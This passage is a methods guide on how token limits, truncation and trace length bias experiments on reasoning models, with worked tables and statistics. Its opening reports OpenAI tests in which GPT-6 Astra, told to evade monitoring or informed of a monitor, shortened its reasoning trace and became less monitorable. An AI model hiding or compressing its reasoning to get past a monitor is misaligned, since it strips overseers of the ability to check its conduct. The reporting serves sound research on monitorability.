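OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra also suggest that shorter output alone can't explain the model's decline in monitorability. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company found that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol "across most output token lengths". OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* cautions that the findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so they may not describe its ordinary behaviour.

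Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that in one of these tests, just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its trace disproportionately. Length is a mediator in that case, so researchers shouldn't adjust for it.

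## How to keep length from deciding the result

Most length problems are easiest to fix before the main experiment, by choosing a token limit high enough for nearly every response to finish. The researcher then has to decide how to treat the few responses that still run out of tokens, and whether to adjust for length in the analysis.

### Choose the limit in a pilot

Verma recommends testing several limits on questions kept apart from the main experiment. The researcher raises the limit until truncation is close to zero and accuracy has nearly stopped rising, with "nearly" defined in advance. These are Verma's results for Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, apparently with thinking off:

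| Token limit | Truncation rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Raising the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens let about 37 more responses finish and added about 15 correct answers. The responses that needed the extra tokens were therefore much less accurate than the rest. A limit of 512 would be enough for a rough score, but not for comparing two models whose scores are one point apart.

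The acceptable truncation rate depends on the size of the effect. Suppose condition A scores *d* points higher than condition B when unfinished responses count as wrong, and the truncation rates are *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub>. If all of B's unfinished responses would have been correct and none of A's, the difference without a token limit would be *d* − *u*<sub>B</sub>. In the opposite case it would be *d* + *u*<sub>A</sub>. If A leads by five points and B's truncation rate is 1%, A would still lead by at least four points without the limit, but if B's rate is 5%, truncation could account for the whole lead.

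The pilot also has to be large enough to detect truncation. If none of *n* independent responses hits the limit, the true rate *u* could still be about 3/*n*, the value at which the chance of seeing no truncation, (1 − *u*)<sup>*n*</sup>, falls to 5%. A pilot with no truncated responses therefore rules out only rates above about 3% if it has 100 responses, or above about 1% if it has 300.

The pilot should include every condition, because the condition with the longest responses determines the limit for all. Verma also warns against reusing a limit from another study, since the right value depends on the model, task, prompt and thinking mode.

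If the token limit changes partway through a study, it is safer to repeat every run, because replacing only the runs that hit the old limit favours runs that needed little reasoning. *When the harness decides success* (2026), a preregistered study of agents playing ARC puzzle games, reports that three runs ended early because the model's reasoning had used up the 8,192 tokens allowed for a summary. The researchers raised that limit to 65,536 and disclosed that three of the eight runs they counted had used the old one.

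### Measuring length takes a higher limit

A limit that is high enough for measuring accuracy may be too low for measuring length. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, studied Qwen3.5 models, some of whose layers keep a running memory of earlier text. They edited the models so that this memory faded twice as fast, which shortened the traces. Here is what they measured for the 4-billion-parameter model on 200 MATH problems at different token limits:

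| Token limit | Unfinished traces, original model | Change in average trace length | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 71.5% | −1.6% | +6.5 points |
| 8,192 | 43.0% | −7.5% | +10.0 |
| 16,384 | 17.0% | −13.0% | +12.5 |
| 34,000 | 3.0% | −12.2% | +0.5 |
| 81,920 | 0.5% | −22.4% | −1.0 |

At 4,096 tokens, the edit seems to have almost no effect on length, because most traces from both versions of the model are cut off at the limit. At 16,384 tokens, the edit seems to make the model much more accurate, but this gain disappears at higher limits. A researcher who tested only one limit could have drawn the wrong conclusion about length or accuracy.

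Even a 3% truncation rate can distort the average length, because the limit cuts off the longest traces. With 200 problems, 3% is six traces. If each had run to 81,920 tokens, the recorded average of 9,700 would have been about 1,440 tokens higher. This may be why the measured saving was larger at the highest limit, but chance could explain part of the difference, since the 95% intervals for the savings at the two highest limits overlap slightly.

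The recorded average is still useful for predicting how many tokens the model will use under that limit, but it doesn't measure how long the traces would have been without one.

Mia and Amini compared edited models with the originals 450 times under limits of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. The accuracy gains came largely from more traces finishing within the limit. Each additional percentage point of finished traces was associated with about 0.9 points more accuracy.

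Their count of unfinished traces probably misses some truncated responses. They counted a response as finished if the model had closed its trace, even if it then ran out of tokens while writing the answer. At 4,096 tokens, the original 4-billion-parameter model closed 28.5% of its traces and got 21.0% of the problems right, so only 74% of the "finished" responses were correct. At 34,000 tokens, that share was 97.9%. We would expect the share to be higher at the lower limit, since mostly easier problems finish there. Many of the responses at 4,096 tokens were probably cut off in the middle of the answer, and checking the stop reason would have shown this.

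### Report truncation for every comparison

Verma suggests reporting every accuracy figure with the token limit, the distribution of response lengths, the share of responses that reached the limit, and the stopping criteria. A study that compares experimental conditions needs this information for each one.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *STEMBIND*, come close to this. They tested models on abstract visual puzzles with thinking on and off, under a limit of 32,768 tokens. For each puzzle, they asked what was in the image, which rule governed it and which option completed it. With thinking on, all ten models they compared did worse on the last two questions. To check whether truncation was responsible, the researchers reported token counts for each model and mode, including these:

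| Model | Thinking | Mean tokens | 95th percentile | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 439 | 1,153 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 5,918 | 17,204 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 548 | 1,842 | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | On | 13,205 | 23,456 | 5.4% |

The last row can't be right. If 5.4% of responses reached 32,768 tokens, the 95th percentile must be 32,768. The researchers may have calculated the percentile without the truncated responses. The figures for Qwen3.5-2B have the same problem.

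Thinking lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy at completing the puzzles by 8.4 points. If the 5.4% truncation rate applies to that question and truncated responses counted as wrong, truncation accounts for at most 5.4 points of the loss, and at least 3.0 points would remain without a token limit. The same calculation leaves a loss of at least 3 points for each of the other nine models, so truncation couldn't explain the result.

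However, the rate seems to be an average over all the questions, and more than three quarters of them only asked what was in the image. The truncation rate for completing the puzzles could be much higher. He and colleagues also repeated the comparison without the responses that had reached the limit, and thinking still lowered accuracy on both types of question. These checks make truncation an unlikely explanation, but a separate rate for each type of question would have made the argument much stronger.

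### Analyse what stays unfinished

Some responses may run out of tokens even at the highest limit the researcher can use. In the earlier example of 100 responses, 60 were correct, 10 were wrong and 30 ran out of tokens. Any estimate of accuracy with no limit depends on what the researcher assumes about those 30.

| Treatment of the 30 unfinished responses | Accuracy with no limit | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
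| Count them as wrong | 60% | None would have been correct |
| Leave them out | 85.7% | They would have been correct as often as the others |
| Worst-case bounds | 60% to 90% | None |

Leaving out unfinished responses is risky because the finished ones are a selected sample. *Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026) asked models to count things in diagrams, such as the number of routes between two points, and marked unreadable answers as wrong. For the main model, the odds of an exact answer fell by a factor of 2.38 each time the correct answer became ten times larger.

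Questions with larger answers probably take more reasoning, so a token limit would tend to cut off responses to them. Suppose a model finishes every response on 100 questions with small answers and gets 90 right. On 100 questions with large answers, it gets 30 right and 20 wrong, and runs out of tokens on 50. The accuracy gap is 60 points if unfinished responses count as wrong and 30 points if the researcher leaves them out. With no limit, the gap could be anywhere from 10 to 60 points. If leaving out unfinished responses changes the study's conclusion, truncation matters, but the new conclusion isn't necessarily correct.

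Worst-case bounds avoid the problem by assuming nothing about the unfinished responses, but they may be too wide to be useful. The researcher can narrow them with an assumption that is easier to defend. For instance, unfinished responses are probably no more accurate than finished ones, and assuming this lowers the upper bound in the first example from 90% to 85.7%. The researcher can also calculate how many unfinished responses would have to be correct to change the conclusion. If another model finishes all the same questions and gets 70 right, the first model would need 10 of its 30 unfinished responses to be correct to tie.

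Better still, with an open model, the researcher can usually resume some of the unfinished responses from the point where the limit stopped them. Suppose 300 of a study's 1,000 responses are unfinished, and the researcher picks 100 of the 300 at random and lets them finish. If 40 are correct, the share for all 300 is probably between 30% and 50%. The range for overall accuracy shrinks from 30 points to about 6, with a third of the compute needed to finish all 300. Unlike drawing new responses to replace the truncated ones, this doesn't fill the data with short traces.

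When two conditions use the same questions, the researcher can also see where a difference in accuracy comes from. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, split the difference into three parts that add up to it exactly: questions answered only under the first condition, only under the second, and under both. Questions answered under neither contribute nothing, because both conditions score zero on them.

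Mia and Amini's results for the 2-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 can be split this way. Under the 34,000-token limit, the edit raised accuracy by 10 points:

| Questions | Correct answers gained or lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the edited model finished | 65 gained | +13.0 points |
| Only the original model finished | 11 lost | −2.2 |
| Both finished | 4 gained, 8 lost | −0.8 |
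| Total | 50 gained | +10.0 |

The edited model's whole gain came from questions that only it finished. With a limit of 81,920 tokens, it scored 0.8 points below the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

The split can also reveal effects in opposite directions. Xu and Chen found that SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, scored 10.8 points higher on GSM8K with thinking off than with thinking on and a 512-token limit. But on the problems it answered in both modes, it did better with thinking on. They caution that when one condition scores higher because the model answers more questions, that doesn't necessarily mean the limit cut off correct answers in the other condition, because the model writes different text in each.

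### What a competing-risks model adds

Competing-risks models come from medical statistics, where a patient may die of one of several causes or still be alive when the study ends. Jiang and colleagues apply the idea to responses, which can end correctly, end incorrectly or still be unfinished at the token limit.

Consider the responses that are still running after *t* tokens. Let *h*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) be the rate per token at which they finish with a correct answer, and *h*<sub>2</sub>(*t*) the rate at which they finish with a wrong one. Over a very short stretch of d*t* tokens, a response keeps running with probability 1 − [*h*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + *h*<sub>2</sub>(*t*)] d*t*. Multiplying these probabilities over every stretch up to *t* gives the chance that the response is still running:

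*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*t*</sup> [*h*<sub>1</sub>(*v*) + *h*<sub>2</sub>(*v*)] d*v*)

To finish correctly at *t* tokens, a response has to keep running until then and finish correctly at that point. The likelihood, which measures how well a choice of rates fits the data, is a product with one term for each response:

- *h*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) *S*(*t*) for a response that ends correctly at *t* tokens
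- *h*<sub>2</sub>(*t*) *S*(*t*) for a response that ends incorrectly at *t* tokens
- *S*(*C*) for a response that is still running at the limit *C*

The researcher then chooses the rates that maximize this product. Jiang and colleagues also add a penalty that keeps the curves from becoming too irregular. A truncated response counts as evidence that the trace was long, without any guess about how it would have ended.

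The chance of a correct finish within *B* tokens is

*F*<sub>1</sub>(*B*) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*B*</sup> *h*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) *S*(*t*) d*t*

This model is useful for predicting accuracy on new questions at any limit up to *C*, or for combining responses collected under different limits. If every response had the same limit and the researcher only wants the accuracy on those questions at a lower limit *B*, they can simply count the correct responses that finished within *B* tokens, provided that lowering the limit wouldn't have changed the text before it.

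The model can't determine what accuracy would be without a limit. The likelihood contains no rates beyond *C*, so two sets of rates that agree up to the limit fit the data equally well, however much they differ after it. In the example, 60% of traces finish correctly by the limit and 30% are still running, so accuracy without a limit could be anything from 60% to 90%, the same as the worst-case bounds. Jiang and colleagues therefore model only the range up to the limit.

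To go further, a researcher has to assume how the rates behave beyond it. The simplest assumption is that both rates are constant throughout. If *n*<sub>1</sub> responses ended correctly, *n*<sub>2</sub> ended incorrectly and all the responses together contain *N* tokens, the logarithm of the likelihood is

*n*<sub>1</sub> ln *h*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub> ln *h*<sub>2</sub> − (*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>)*N*

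This is largest when *h*<sub>1</sub> = *n*<sub>1</sub>/*N* and *h*<sub>2</sub> = *n*<sub>2</sub>/*N*. The share of responses that would eventually end correctly is *h*<sub>1</sub>/(*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>), which is 60/70, or 85.7%, in the example. This equals the finished-only accuracy, so the more elaborate method still relies on the assumption it was meant to avoid.

The assumption is also poor. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the rate of correct finishes fell at higher token counts, and for five of the ten model configurations the rate of wrong finishes eventually exceeded it. If wrong finishes remained more frequent than correct ones beyond the limit, fewer than half of the 30 unfinished responses would end correctly, and accuracy with no limit would be below 75%. Responses stuck in a loop might never finish.

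### Forcing an answer changes the experiment

Budget forcing, which makes a model answer at a set point, is a good way to measure what the model can do with a given amount of reasoning. But it is a new experimental condition, so the forced answers can't replace the ones that the unfinished responses would have given.

Xu and Chen tested budget forcing on several models and sets of questions. In the ordinary condition, the trace and answer shared 512 tokens. In the forced condition, the software ended the trace after 512 tokens and allowed up to 1,500 more for the answer. Truncation was clearly lower in the forced condition for nine of twelve combinations of model and question set. They point out that the forced condition also had a higher total limit, 2,012 tokens instead of 512, so the result can't separate the effect of forcing from the effect of the extra tokens.

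They also ran the models with an ordinary limit of 1,536 tokens, which gives a partial comparison. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions about people's age and survival:

| Condition | Total tokens allowed | Responses with a readable answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limit | 512 | 0.1% | About 0% |
| Ordinary limit | 1,536 | 34.1% | 23.5% |
| Forced end of trace after 512 tokens | 2,012 | 70.5% | 40.4% |

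Forcing probably helped, because the extra 476 tokens seem too few to double the share of readable answers. Testing an ordinary limit of 2,012 tokens would settle this. Comparing the results with those from the ordinary 512-token limit would show the effect of the larger allowance, and comparing them with the forced condition would show the effect of ending the trace early.

A forced answer can also be little more than a guess. On these questions, always giving the most common answer would have scored 53.9%, well above the score in the forced condition. Forcing answers made the data more complete but did not show that the model could do the task.

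Researchers who force answers should therefore report how often they did so in each condition, and give accuracy separately for forced and natural endings. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which studies how reasoning models interpret words like "some" and "or", forces traces closed at the limit and lists that limit for every experiment. The forcing prompt may itself change the model's answer, which researchers can check by using the same prompt after complete traces. The length of a forced trace is still right-censored, because the trace would have continued past the limit.

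### Decide whether to adjust for length

Once the responses are complete, the researcher has to decide whether to control for length, either by comparing only traces of similar length or by adjusting for it statistically. The decision depends on how length affects the comparison in that study, and the following two invented examples show why the researcher can't decide from the numbers alone.

In the first case, a researcher wants to know whether a monitor is more likely to raise a false alarm when an honest trace contains an expression of doubt. Long traces are more likely to contain one, and they also give the monitor more to misread.

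| Honest traces | With doubt, flagged | Without doubt, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Long | 32 of 80 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All | 34 of 100 (34%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

Expressions of doubt seem to raise the false alarm rate by 18 points, but the difference disappears among traces of similar length. Length is a confounder here, and adjusting for it gives the right answer.

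In the second example, the researcher tells a model to check its work on 100 questions chosen at random and leaves the prompt unchanged on another 100. The instruction makes most traces longer, and the extra checking catches mistakes.

| Traces | With instruction, correct | Without instruction, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12 of 20 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Long | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
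| All | 76 of 100 (76%) | 64 of 100 (64%) |

Again, the overall difference disappears among traces of similar length, but this time the 12-point benefit is real. The researcher assigned the instruction at random before the model wrote anything, so length can't have influenced the assignment. Length is a mediator, so adjusting for it erases the benefit, and the overall comparison is the right one.

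Adjusting for a mediator can also make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose a different instruction makes every trace long but has no effect on accuracy, which is 90% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, and half of the questions are hard. Without the instruction, the model writes long traces only on hard questions, so its long traces are 50% accurate. With the instruction, every trace is long and accuracy is 70%. Comparing only the long traces makes the instruction seem to raise accuracy by 20 points, because the long traces written with it cover all the questions, while those written without it cover only the hard ones.

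Length can also be the outcome a study measures. Mia and Amini tested whether their edit shortened reasoning, so adjusting for length would have removed the effect they were measuring. In that case, the main concern is truncation.

Whether to adjust for trace length can depend on the question being asked. A study by He and colleagues examined cases where a model stated the correct rule for a puzzle but applied it to the wrong part. With thinking on, this happened 15.1 times per 100 puzzles in the shortest third of traces and 30.4 times in the longest third. With thinking off, it happened 13.8 times per 100. Harder puzzles could produce both longer traces and more of these errors, so a test of whether length itself causes the errors has to account for difficulty, for example by comparing traces of the same puzzle. But if the question is whether turning thinking on causes more of these errors,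 adjusting for length would be a mistake, because the extra length is part of what thinking does.

The strongest design for studying the effect of length itself assigns length at random. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a preregistered study of seven models, originally planned to use the number of reasoning steps a model took as its main explanatory variable, but switched to randomly assigned length before collecting data. The number of steps a model actually takes depends on the question and on how the reasoning is going, while a randomly assigned length depends on neither. One analysis in *Entertain, then Cancel* is open to this confounding because it is based on the number of thinking tokens each model actually used.

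Even when trace length is randomly assigned, asking for a short trace may also change how the model reasons, so the experiment measures the effect of the request and not of length alone. Reporting the actual lengths is still useful because it shows whether the assignment worked. If the traces didn't follow the requested lengths, a finding of no effect would be weak evidence that length doesn't matter.

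When the numbers could support either reading, the researcher should choose the main analysis before seeing the results and explain why. The researcher can then report the other analysis as a secondary result. If the analysis needs to adjust for length, the method has to suit the measure. Dividing a count by the number of tokens works for some trace features but not for others.

### A checklist

**Before the main experiment**

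1. Write down whether the question is about performance under a particular limit or with no limit.
2. Test several limits on separate questions, including every condition, and choose one at which truncation is well below the smallest difference that matters.
3. Decide how to treat unfinished responses and whether to adjust for length, and write down why.

**While collecting responses**

4. Save the full text and stop reason of every response, and check that each has a closed trace and a usable answer.
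5. Check the judge or monitor for truncation too.
6. If the limit changes, repeat every condition in full.

**In the analysis**

7. Report the limit, the distribution of lengths and the truncation rate for each condition and type of question.
8. Count unfinished responses both ways. If the conclusion changes, raise the limit or let a random sample of them finish.
9. Label forced answers and report them separately.
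10. Adjust for length if it is a confounder. Leave it alone if it is a mediator or the outcome.
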